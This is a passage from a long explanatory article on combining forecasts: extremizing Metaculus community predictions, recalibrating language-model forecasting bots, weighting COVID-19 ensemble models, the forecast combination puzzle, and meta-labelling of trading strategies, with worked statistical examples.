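The commenter gave no error bars, and a rough calculation suggests they matter. If there were 600 binary questions after July 2018 and the two forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference in Brier scores would be about 0.003. The gap of 0.001 at resolution would then be indistinguishable from zero, while the gap of 0.009 over all times would be almost three standard errors. The commenter also tried only one start date, 13 months after the algorithm appeared, and another could give a different answer. The employee's more favourable comparison did not separate early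 questions from late ones, so the two results may be compatible.

Later scores were also close. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for the algorithm and 0.108 for the community. In March 2023, the averages over all times were 0.120 and 0.126. The algorithm scored much better than the community on questions about artificial intelligence (0.168 compared with 0.237), but only a few dozen of those had resolved. The postdiction scored 0.146 on these questions, so hindsight improved the score by another 0.022.

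Metaculus retired the algorithm in November 2024 and gives no reason in its FAQ. It had rewritten its entire site that year and made the code open source. *The State of Metaculus* (christian, 2025) describes these changes but does not mention the algorithm, so any connection between them and its retirement is a guess.

### How extremizing works

The Metaculus Prediction's push towards 0% or 100% is known as extremizing. The usual method multiplies the log-odds of a forecast by a factor d. If f is the combined forecast and g is the extremized one:

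ln(g/(1 − g)) = d × ln(f/(1 − f))

A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying the log-odds by d = 1.5 gives 1.271, which corresponds to odds of 3.56 and a new forecast of 78.1%. A forecast of 30% falls to 21.9%, and a forecast of 50% does not change. A factor of 1 leaves every forecast unchanged, and a factor between 0 and 1 moves forecasts towards 50%.

The main argument for extremizing is that forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 2.33³, or 12.7, which is a probability of 92.7%. The right extremizing factor here is 3. If all three had read the same news article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the right factor would be 1. Most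 crowds are probably somewhere between these two cases, and you can't tell where from the average alone.

Random errors are a second reason why averages can be too cautious. A person who should say 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so these errors pull the average towards 50%. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, describes both effects and uses four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people for geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. In these forecasts, simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods, such as prediction markets, also made better use of the information spread across the crowd.

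This supports the idea that averaging forecasts wastes information, but it does not show how far to extremize. An earlier study by Satopää and others (2014) estimated the best extremizing factor for a set of geopolitical questions and found that extremizing helped. Critics point out that the researchers chose the factor after the outcomes were known.

### A factor from theory

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) derived an extremizing factor without fitting it to past outcomes. They imagined an opponent who knows the aggregation method and distributes information among the forecasters to make that method perform as badly as possible. Roughly, the opponent must ensure that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. The best factor in this worst case rises with the number of forecasters and approaches √3, or about 1.73.

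Their method moves forecasts away from what the forecasters would have believed before seeing any evidence, which need not be 50%. If L stands for log-odds and b is that starting probability, then:

L(g) = L(b) + d × (L(f) − L(b))

The choice of b can reverse the direction of the correction. About 36% of the resolved binary questions on Metaculus had the answer yes. With d = 1.73, a forecast of 40% falls to 33% if b is 50%, but rises to 43% if b is 36%.

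A researcher tested this on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. All the methods in the table give more weight to recent forecasts. Lower scores are better in both columns. The Metaculus Prediction was available for only 774 of the questions, so its scores are not strictly comparable.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Derived factor, with b = 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Factor of 1.55, chosen on these questions | 0.111 | 0.350 |
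| Derived factor, with b = 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.111 | 0.361 |
| Average log-odds, not extremized | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |

With b at 50%, the derived factor did about as well as the one chosen using the outcomes. This is good evidence that the benefit of extremizing on these questions did not come only from searching for a good factor. One coefficient fitted to 899 questions could also hardly overfit. By the formula for fitting noise, it would lower the in-sample Brier score by only about 0.0001, compared with the observed gain of 0.005.

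The best result in the table did use hindsight, because the 36% came from the answers to the same questions. A forecaster could use that figure in advance only if the share of questions answered yes stayed about the same. The theory also concerns estimates of numerical quantities, and applying it to log-odds extends it. Neyman cautioned that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data.

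The simplest improvement was to give more weight to recent forecasts, which required no outcome data. It lowered the median's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.121, more than twice the gain from extremizing.

### A crowd that became less underconfident

The stronger objection to extremizing is that the crowd's calibration may change. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards. An extremizing factor that suited the earlier forecasts would have been too large for the later ones.

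For example, suppose events that the early crowd rated at 70% happened 78% of the time. Extremizing with d = 1.5 would improve the expected Brier score by 0.0064. If such events later happened only 71% of the time, the same correction would worsen the score by 0.0049.

The commenter who analysed these calibration figures also warned that unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve its past forecasts. The forum discussion shows how easily people start searching for one. The first factor participants tried made the forecasts slightly worse. They then tried 1.5, which beat the other methods on recent questions.

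A supporter of extremizing proposed a fairer procedure: choose the factor that worked best on the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next 100. The supporter gave this about a 70% chance of beating the unextremized forecast. The commenter then checked the procedure on past data with a rolling-origin evaluation. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized forecast was marginally ahead, but its accuracy was almost the same as that of the unextremized average and the median.

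The Metaculus Prediction also extremized, so changes in the crowd may help explain why it lost its lead. However, the dates do not match neatly, because the comparison in which the algorithm did worse starts in July 2018, while the calibration figures are split at 2020. The algorithm also weighted users by reputation, so the extremizing may not have been the part that failed.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, but later forecasters can see it. If they use it in their own forecasts, their information overlaps more, which weakens the case for extremizing.

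### Recalibrating language models

Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can also be the base models. A forecasting bot typically searches for news about a question, gives the results to a language model and asks for a probability. It may repeat this several times and combine the answers. Language models often hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%, and developers try to correct this with Platt scaling:

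ln(g/(1 − g)) = a + d × ln(f/(1 − f))

This is extremizing with an extra term. The constant a raises or lowers all the forecasts, which helps if the answer is yes less often than the bot's forecasts imply. The developer fits a and d to questions that have already resolved.

A system built by Phan and others in 2024 outscored the human crowd only after this step. On 177 Metaculus questions, Platt scaling lowered the system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The crowd's forecasts, which received no such correction, scored 0.0952. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.005, so the system's lead of 0.0018 could easily be due to chance.

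The questions had also resolved before the system forecast them, so search results could have leaked the answers. Halawi, another researcher, informally tested the system on a different set of questions in September 2024 and found that the result did not hold.

Another system, from 2025, uses Platt scaling as its last step. It had a Brier score of about 0.100 on 64 questions that were still open when it made its forecasts. Its developers considered 64 questions too few to show whether its accuracy differed from that of the market prices they compared it with. The test also covered the whole system, so it does not show how much the Platt scaling helped.

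Metaculus has tested recalibration in its regular tournaments for bots. On forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, a logistic correction improved the average Brier score by 0.016 on binary questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were highly significant, so the bots' probabilities had a pattern of errors that a simple curve could describe. The result is evidence about later tournaments only if the curve also works on questions it wasn't fitted to. Newer language models may also hedge less, and so need a different correction.

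### Capping and the next season

Some developers cap their bots' forecasts instead, for example by changing anything above 95% to 95%. Unlike extremizing, this makes the most confident forecasts more cautious. It limits the damage from occasional large errors, such as when a bot misreads a question and is almost certain of the wrong answer.

Under a log score, reducing a forecast from 99% to 95% worsens the score by 0.041 when the event happens and improves it by 1.609 when it doesn't. The cap therefore helps if 99% forecasts are wrong more than about 2.5% of the time. A well-calibrated bot's 99% forecasts would be wrong only 1% of the time, so the cap would slightly worsen its score.

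*FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) provides evidence in favour of capping. The survey followed the autumn 2025 tournament and covered 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with a bot's score (p = 0.005), the strongest difference Metaculus found between more and less successful winners. About seven of the top 15 bots (47%) used a cap, compared with about four of the remaining winners (29%).

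*FutureEval*, a Metaculus newsletter, later described recalibration and capping as worthwhile. But the survey had also examined research sources, development time, base rates and other features. Among 33 independent features with no real effect, at least one would have a p-value of 0.005 or lower about 15% of the time.

The next tournament offered a check on new questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that it had 173 bots and 297 scored questions about events from January to May 2026. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared developers' survey answers with the scores of up to 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions. It tested 33 features, five of which also have published correlations from the autumn.

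| Feature | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating explicit base rates | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Testing against the community's forecasts | −0.32 (winners only) | 0.17 |
| Development time | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The correlation for capping disappeared. This may be partly because the two surveys covered different groups of bots, but the autumn correlation was also the strongest of several, so selection bias had probably inflated it.

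Extremizing had a correlation of −0.30 with performance in the spring (p = 0.055). After Metaculus adjusted for the number of features, none of the 33 results was statistically significant. Even the strongest, a correlation of 0.42 for using the language model GPT-5.4, could have been a false positive.

The negative figure for extremizing does not show that the adjustment made any bot worse. Developers whose bots had other weaknesses may have been more likely to extremize, and the survey did not record which extremizing factors they used. Comparing each bot's forecasts before and after the adjustment would test its effect more directly.

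## COVID-19 forecasts: weights learned from past accuracy against a simple median

In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began combining forecasts from many teams in universities, government and industry into a single weekly forecast. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the result. The teams' models were the base models, and the organisers had to decide whether to treat them all alike or add a meta-model that gave more weight to the teams with the best recent record. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes almost two years of experiments on this question.

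The teams forecast weekly reported cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. They submitted each forecast as a set of quantiles, seven for cases and 23 for deaths. A 90% quantile of 1,300 cases means the team thought there was a 90% chance that the count would be 1,300 or lower.

The simplest way to combine the teams' forecasts is to average each quantile, but one extreme forecast can then ruin the result. In February 2021, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths, which a revision a week later spread over earlier dates. Before the revision, teams' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and this equally weighted median was the benchmark that learned weights had to beat.

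### How the Hub scored and weighted the teams

The Hub measured accuracy with the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises each quantile for its distance from the outcome. For the 90% quantile, the penalty per case is nine times as large when the outcome is above the quantile as when it is below, because the outcome should rarely be that high. For the 50% quantile, the penalty per case is the same on both sides. The WIS is the average penalty over all the quantiles, so it is measured in cases or deaths, and lower is better.

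For example, a team might give 800, 1,000 and 1,300 cases as its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. If 1,100 cases occur, the penalties are 60, 100 and 40, and the WIS is 67. If 1,500 occur, the penalties are 140, 500 and 360, and the WIS is 333.

To compare teams that had forecast different weeks and states, Ray and colleagues calculated a relative WIS. A baseline that simply repeats the latest count, with growing uncertainty, scores 1, and a better model scores less. If rₘ is the relative WIS of team m, its weight is:

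wₘ = e^(−θrₘ) / Σⱼ e^(−θrⱼ)

The sum runs over all the teams in the combination. The parameter θ sets how strongly the weights depend on past accuracy, as this example with three teams shows:

| Relative WIS | Weight if θ = 0 | Weight if θ = 5 | Weight if θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 9% | 2% |

Each week, the meta-model scored the teams on the previous 12 weeks and kept the best ten. It then set θ to the value that would have given the combined forecast the lowest WIS over the same 12 weeks, and used a weighted median to combine the ten teams' new forecasts. A second version used a weighted mean.

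This meta-model had little room to overfit, because its weights could not be negative and always summed to one, and it fitted a single θ for all states, quantiles and horizons. But the relative scores in the formula are also estimates. Twelve weeks of forecasts for some 50 states contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because a wave of infections often rises and falls in many states at about the same time.

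### Developed on one year, tested on the next

Ray and colleagues developed their methods on forecasts from late July 2020 to the end of April 2021. They tried training on the past 4, 8 or 12 weeks or on all past data, using different numbers of teams, and setting separate weights for each horizon and each quantile. None of this extra flexibility gave a consistent improvement, and separate weights for each quantile made the forecasts worse. They settled on ten teams and 12 weeks, in the middle of the range they had tested, which leaves less selection bias than picking the best-scoring combination.

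Ray and colleagues also trained every version on the data available on the day of the forecast, to avoid leakage from later revisions. Health authorities often revised their counts, which could change which teams appeared most accurate.

The developers fixed the methods for the main comparison on 3 May 2021, then tested them on new forecasts every week until 14 March 2022. In this rolling-origin evaluation, the test outcomes did not yet exist when the developers made their choices.

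During development, the median with trained weights did better than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. In the test, it again did better for deaths, in nearly every week. The Hub adopted it for its official forecasts of deaths in November 2021.

For cases, the ensembles with trained weights were less accurate than the equally weighted median. Their average WIS was higher by about 2,387 for the weighted median and about 2,005 for the weighted mean. For a forecast of a single number, the WIS equals the absolute error, so these differences are comparable to missing by another 2,000 to 2,400 cases per state per week.

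Errors are much larger in populous states and near the peak of a wave, so the average does not describe a typical week. In the paper's chart of the differences, these two averages fall outside the plotted range, although the middle half of the results fits within it. A minority of very bad forecasts probably caused most of the loss.

### Why the weights failed for cases

Until June 2021, the meta-model for cases relied on a strong model, LNQ-ens1. When the LNQ-ens1 team stopped submitting forecasts, much of the weight moved to another model, Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best relative WIS. But it continued to predict growth as the wave began to subside, and a few weeks later, when its recent success had given it a large weight, it had the worst score of all.

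The same thing happened with another model in January 2022, during the Omicron wave. JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to predict the initial rise, so its weight increased. Its forecasts were then too high near the peak.

A simplified example shows how a 12-week window produces this pattern. Suppose a steady model always has a relative WIS of 0.8. A second model scores 1.0 in normal weeks, 0.4 during six weeks of rapid growth and 1.8 after the peak. With θ fixed at 10 and each week counted equally, the second model's weight changes as follows:

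| Time | Second model's average over the past 12 weeks | Its weight | Its score that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth begins | 1.00 | 12% | 0.4 |
| Growth ends | 0.70 | 73% | 1.8 |
| Two weeks later | 0.83 | 42% | 1.8 |
| Three weeks later | 0.90 | 27% | 1.8 |

The second model's weight changes too late, so it is small when the model would help most and large when the model does the most harm. In practice, the delay is longer, because nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed.

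Ray and colleagues checked this pattern at 159 local peaks in cases. In forecasts made a week before a peak, the trained methods were more accurate than the equally weighted median for the peak week, but had much larger errors for the weeks after it. The researchers also calculated which weights would have been best in each week. These were only weakly related from one week to the next, so even a perfect estimate of last month's best weights would have been little help in choosing new ones.

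Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because people usually die some time after they test positive. Recent case counts can therefore help a model predict a turning point in deaths, while forecasters of cases had no equally good early signal. A few models of deaths remained accurate throughout, and the meta-model identified them. One was Karlen-pypm, whose case forecasts were very unstable.

The success with deaths helps explain the failure with cases. Both sets of forecasts used the same formula, 12-week window and test period, so a badly overfitted formula or leakage in the training data would probably have hurt the forecasts of deaths too. The main difference was that the relative accuracy of the case models kept changing, a form of nonstationarity.

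The meta-model had only one parameter and was tested in time order, but neither protected it from this. Results from the development period showed how well the weights worked while a reliable team was contributing, but not how well they would work after that team left.

### A cap on the weights and a test in Europe

In January 2022, Ray and colleagues examined whether limiting each team's weight would have helped. They tried limits from 10%, which gives all ten teams equal weight, to 100%, which is no limit. For cases, limits of 20% or 30% worked best and lowered the average WIS considerably, mostly by improving a few forecasts near the peaks. For deaths, a limit of 30% or more made little difference, because the meta-model had rarely given one team that much weight.

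The Hub introduced a 30% cap in its trained forecasts that month. A cap is a sensible precaution when a model's accuracy can collapse, but how much it helps is uncertain. Ray and colleagues call the analysis post hoc and advise caution, because they thought of the cap after seeing the large weights and tested it on the same forecasts.

They also applied the original methods, without a cap, to forecasts for 32 European countries over the same test period. This time the trained weights did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths.

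Missing forecasts may explain part of this result. In the US, nearly every team covered all 50 states, but about half of the European teams covered only a few countries. The meta-model selected ten teams for Europe as a whole, so in many countries only a few of them had submitted a forecast. The equally weighted median used every available team. The meta-model had worked for deaths in the US but failed in Europe with the same formula and settings.

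### What it costs to estimate a weight

Economists had encountered the same problem long before the pandemic. In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed how to calculate the best weights for two forecasts from the size of their errors and the correlation between them. Yet many studies found that a simple average did as well or better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) traces the name "forecast combination puzzle" to a 2004 study by Stock and Watson, in which the simple average was among the best methods for combining forecasts of economic growth in seven countries.

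This is a puzzle because a method that chooses weights could choose equal ones. If it knew the best weights, it would never do worse than the simple average. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, attribute the result to the accuracy lost in estimating the best weights.

Take two unbiased forecasts, y₁ and y₂, and combine them as wy₁ + (1 − w)y₂. If their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the combined error for a fixed weight is:

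V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate w from past data. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, the variance becomes:

V(w) + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

The second term is the error added by estimating the weight. It is zero if the two forecasts are always the same, since any weight then gives the same result, and it grows as the forecasts disagree more.

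Disagreement between the forecasts makes a wrong weight more harmful, but it also makes the right weight easier to estimate. When the weight w is estimated by least squares from n past periods, its variance is roughly V*/(n × var(y₁ − y₂)), where V* is the error variance at the best weight. The two effects cancel, so estimating the weight adds about V*/n to the error variance of the combined forecast.

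The table applies this to two forecasters. The first one's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the second is either slightly or much worse. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the record covers 12 periods.

| | Second forecaster's standard deviation is 11 | Second forecaster's standard deviation is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the first forecaster | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Error variance with equal weights | 82.8 | 118.8 |
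| Error variance if the best weight were known | 81.8 | 96.4 |
| Cost of estimating the weight | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Error variance with the estimated weight | 88.6 | 104.5 |

When the forecasters are similar, the best weight would reduce the error by only 1.0 compared with the average, but estimating that weight adds 6.8. The estimated weight has a standard error of 0.25, so a best weight of 0.59 could easily come out as 0.35 or 0.85. The forecaster would need about 82 periods for the reduction to offset the added error.

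When the second forecaster is much worse, the possible gain is 22.3, and estimating the weight is worthwhile even with 12 periods. But using the first forecaster alone would be better, with an error variance of 100. When the record is short, the approximation somewhat understates the error added by estimating the weight, so the case for estimating weights is slightly weaker than the table shows.

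Claeskens and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 30 past observations. Estimating the weight raised the error variance by 3% to 4% compared with equal weights when the best weight was close to one half, which is near the 1/30 that the approximation predicts. It lowered the variance by up to about 15% when the best weight was far from one half.

They also tested a simpler weight based only on the size of each forecaster's errors, ignoring the correlation between forecasters' errors. It was at most about 1% worse when the forecasts were equally good, and it achieved most of the gain when they were not.

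The Hub's formula resembles this simpler weight because it uses each team's score and ignores how similar the teams' errors are. Estimating the weights should therefore have added fairly little error, which is another reason to attribute most of the loss on cases to changes in the teams' accuracy.

### How much better weights could be

Estimating the weights adds more error as the number of forecasters grows. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, put the increase at roughly (m − 1)/T of the error variance, for m forecasters and T past periods. With seven forecasters and 100 periods, that is 6%.

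They compared this with the possible gain from perfect weights. In simulations of equally accurate forecasters with positively correlated errors, the gain was below 5% in the vast majority of cases. These assumptions were based on real forecasts of US economic growth, in which forecasters tended to have similar error variances and make the same mistakes.

Elliott and Liao also tested weights on those forecasts, which came from a survey that started in 1968. They examined 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. The estimated weights beat the average in every group in-sample, as least squares guarantees, but the average won in about half the groups out-of-sample. The groups share many forecasters, so they provide less evidence than 6,648 independent tests would, but the in-sample advantage clearly did not predict which method would win out-of-sample.

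Averaging works less well when some forecasts are nearly copies of each other, because the average counts the same information several times. In the worst case that Elliott and Liao identified, it was best to discard the redundant forecasts and average the rest.

Qian and colleagues also warn that the simple average is not always a safe choice. Many studies screened their forecasts before combining them, which removed the poor ones and left little for weights to improve. Researchers may also be less likely to emphasise results in which the average did badly. Qian and colleagues list structural breaks, or sudden nonstationarity, among the causes of the puzzle.

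Small differences between combinations are also hard to detect. *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, lists several explanations for the puzzle, including gains too small to outweigh estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that when two combinations use the same base models, chance variation in those models' forecasts can hide even a large difference due to the weights. A standard test may then find no difference even though one set of weights is better.

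### What forecast hubs found in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have tested trained weights again, with mixed results. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied the Hub's formula to forecasts of influenza hospital admissions in the US. They kept the 30% cap and used windows of 2, 4 and 6 weeks, each with a weighted median and a weighted mean. The table shows the WIS of some of these combinations divided by that of the equally weighted median, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

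| Combination | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, 6-week median | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| National, 4-week median | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| National, 2-week mean | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| States, 6-week median | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| States, 2-week median | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

At least one trained combination beat the equally weighted median in every season, but the best combination changed from season to season. The national 2-week mean did best in 2024–25, when its error was 20% below the benchmark's, but two years earlier its error was more than twice the benchmark's. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, which had several peaks. To choose a window on that basis, a forecaster would have to know in advance what kind of season was coming.

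Choosing the previous season's winner would not have worked at the national level. The 4-week median had the lowest WIS in 2022–23 (2,502, against 2,503 for the 6-week median) but did 11% worse than the benchmark the next season. The 6-week median had the lowest WIS in 2023–24 and then did 8% worse than the benchmark the following season.

The state results are more encouraging, because the 2-week median beat the benchmark in all three seasons. But if six unrelated combinations each had an even chance of beating the benchmark in each season, at least one would beat it in all three about 55% of the time. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equally weighted median may be the best choice until one trained method wins more consistently.

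Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, studied European COVID-19 forecasts for five countries over 52 weeks. For each country, they chose the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models that had performed best over the previous four weeks. This avoided the missing forecasts that may have hurt Ray and colleagues' earlier European test. The selected models did about as well as the median of all models, but for deaths they more often did worse. Weighting them by recent accuracy made little difference. These results suggest that missing forecasts were not the only problem in the earlier test, though the two studies' data largely overlap, so this is not fully independent evidence.

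Adding models helped more than choosing among them. The largest improvement usually came from going from two models to four, and adding more helped less or not at all.

The usefulness of individual models also changed during a single season, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. One experimental model of COVID-19 hospital pressures increased the error of combinations that included it by up to 50% around December, but was better than average towards the end of the season. The official combination was rarely the most accurate forecast, but it typically beat most of the individual models.

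Weighting models also gave disappointing results in Germany, where another meta-model succeeded. In *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) studied estimates of how many recent COVID-19 hospitalisations would still appear in delayed reports. They tested several ways of weighting eight models. Most made the scores worse, and the few that gave modest improvements were generally the simple ones.

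Correcting each model separately worked better. For each quantile, Amaral and colleagues multiplied the model's estimate of the missing hospitalisations by a factor fitted to about three months of past results. This improved almost all the models. Their most common fault was predicting too narrow a range of outcomes, which seems to have lasted long enough for a correction learned in one month to help in the next.

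## Trading: models that decide when to trust a strategy

A trading strategy is a base model that forecasts whether a price will rise or fall. A meta-model can decide how much money to risk on that forecast without changing it. Meta-labelling does this by learning from past trades which new ones are likely to succeed. Volatility management uses a fixed formula that shrinks a strategy's positions after months of large price swings. Meta-labelling has much more room to overfit than volatility management, which has almost none, but both can perform worse on new data than they did on past data.

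### How meta-labelling works

Marcos López de Prado described meta-labelling in the 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*. The base model, or primary model, chooses the side of each trade (buy or sell). The trader then labels each past trade 1 if it made money and 0 if it did not, so the label records whether the base model was right. For example, when a price rises from 100 to 103 over ten days, the label is 1 if the base model said buy and 0 if it said sell.

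The meta-model, or secondary model, learns to predict these labels from inputs such as recent volatility (the standard deviation of returns) or the base model's recent hit rate. For each new trade, it estimates the probability that the trade will succeed. The trader can skip trades that are unlikely to succeed or stake more on those that are likely to.

Two measures describe such a filter. Precision is the share of accepted signals that succeed, and recall is the share of all successful signals that the filter accepts. Suppose the base model issues 1,000 signals and is right 53% of the time, and the meta-model accepts 400 of them:

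| | Signals | Successes | Failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 530 | 470 | 53% | 100% |
| Accepted by the filter | 400 | 228 | 172 | 57% | 43% |
| Rejected by the filter | 600 | 302 | 298 | – | – |

The filter rejects more than half of the successful trades, but this barely reduces profit before costs because the rejected signals are almost evenly split between wins and losses. If every trade gains or loses one unit, the full set earns 60 units before costs and the accepted set earns 56. With a cost of 0.05 units per trade, the full set earns 10 and the accepted set earns 36.

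With fewer trades, luck also averages out less. Before costs, the Sharpe ratio is roughly proportional to (2 × precision − 1) × √n for n independent trades of equal size. The filter raises this figure by 48%, from 1.90 to 2.80. A filter that accepted 400 signals at random would keep the precision at 53% and lower the Sharpe ratio by 37%. A filter that accepts 400 signals needs a precision of 54.7% to leave the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

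### Whether a narrower task reduces overfitting

López de Prado argues that meta-labelling limits the effects of overfitting because machine learning chooses only the size of a bet, not its side. The base model can then be a simple rule with an economic rationale and few fitted parameters.

The argument holds for an all-or-nothing filter on top of a profitable rule. A filter that has learned only noise accepts trades more or less at random, so it skips some good trades but doesn't turn a buy into a sell.

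This approach works less well when the meta-model also decides how much to bet. The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For an even bet with probability p of success, that stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of capital. If p is 53%, the stake is 6%, and capital typically grows about sixfold over 1,000 trades. If an overfitted meta-model estimates p at 57%, the stake rises to 14%, and capital typically falls by about three quarters over the same 1,000 trades, even though the base model is still right 53% of the time.

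Predicting success is also no easier than predicting direction, since both labels have two values and are mostly noise. Suppose half of the signals have a true success rate of 58% and the other half 48%, for an average of 53%. A meta-model that separated the two groups perfectly would explain a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, which is about 1% of the total of 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.249, and the rest would be luck. By the formula for fitting noise, a linear meta-model with ten inputs would need about 1,000 independent trades before the gain from learning this pattern equaled the error added by the noise.

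What matters is how many quantities the trader fits and how much data there is to fit them. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) studies the replication ratio, the fraction of an in-sample Sharpe ratio that a strategy achieves out-of-sample, and shows that it falls as the number of parameters rises. For a strategy with p fitted weights, T years of data and a true annual Sharpe ratio of S at the best weights, a simple approximation is:

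replication ratio ≈ S²/(S² + p/T)

If S is 1 and the record covers five years, a strategy with two weights keeps about 71% of its in-sample Sharpe ratio on new data, and one with ten weights keeps about 33%. Meta-labelling can therefore reduce overfitting if it replaces one large model with a fixed rule and a small filter. Adding a large filter to a fitted model increases overfitting, and the filter must also be trained on out-of-fold predictions from that model.

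### Trades that overlap in time

The number of trades usually overstates how much data the meta-model has. If the base model opens a trade every day and holds each for ten days, trades opened on consecutive days share nine days of price changes, so they often succeed or fail together.

If daily price changes are independent and equally variable, and all the trades are on the same side, the returns of two trades opened k days apart have a correlation of 1 − k/h, where h is the holding period in days. For n trades whose returns each have variance σ², the variance of the average return is approximately:

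(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × Σ(1 − k/h)] = (σ²/n) × h

The sum runs from k = 1 to h − 1. The effective sample size is n/h, which is the number of independent trades that would give the same precision. With ten-day trades, 1,000 returns carry as much information as 100 independent ones.

Labels are slightly less correlated than returns because they record only whether a trade made money. When gains and losses are about equally likely, a correlation of ρ between two normally distributed returns becomes (2/π) × arcsin(ρ) between their labels. For ten-day trades, the factor by which overlap reduces the effective sample size falls from 10 to about 7.4, so 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. The standard error of a 53% hit rate is then 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 labels were independent, so the trader could not distinguish this base model from a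 coin toss after four years of daily signals.

The filter's apparent gain is just as uncertain. Volatility changes slowly, so a filter based on it tends to accept or reject trades in long runs. In that case, the rise in precision from 53% to 57% has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 1.9 points if the trades were independent.

López de Prado's book suggests weighting each trade by its uniqueness. For every day a trade is open, the trader divides one by the number of trades open that day, then averages the results. If a trader opens a ten-day trade every day, each trade has a uniqueness of 1/10, so 1,000 trades have a total uniqueness of 100. These weights stop a few crowded periods from dominating the fit, but if the overlap is constant, every trade gets the same weight and the fit doesn't change. Purging prevents leakage between overlapping trades, but like weighting, it cannot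 add information.

### Two tests of meta-labelling

Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, reported a favourable test on a strategy in actual use. They used 464 trades from 2013 to 2019 and 153 inputs, including several measures of market volatility. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the earlier trades to predict whether a trade would be profitable. The model then excluded trades between January 2018 and October 2019 that it predicted would lose money.

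| | Original strategy | Filter with all inputs | Filter with 24 selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Cumulative return | 5.6% | 9.7% | 10.5% |

The test used data from after the training period, which is a strength, but it covered only 22 months. A Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, or 0.74 for this test. If the filtered and original returns had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios would be about 0.57, larger than either gain. Detecting a true gain of 0.38 with 80% power would take about 26 years of returns.

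Man and Chan averaged the filtered results over 100 random forests with different seeds. This removes the luck involved in fitting a forest, but every forest filtered the same 22 months of trades. With all the inputs, the filter classified 53.8% of the test trades correctly, down from 60.0% on the validation data. Using only selected inputs raised test accuracy to between 60.0% and 62.8%, depending on the selection method. Man and Chan do not discuss whether the trades overlapped.

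The test was not independent either, because both researchers worked for QTS Capital Management, the firm that ran the strategy. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the data are proprietary.

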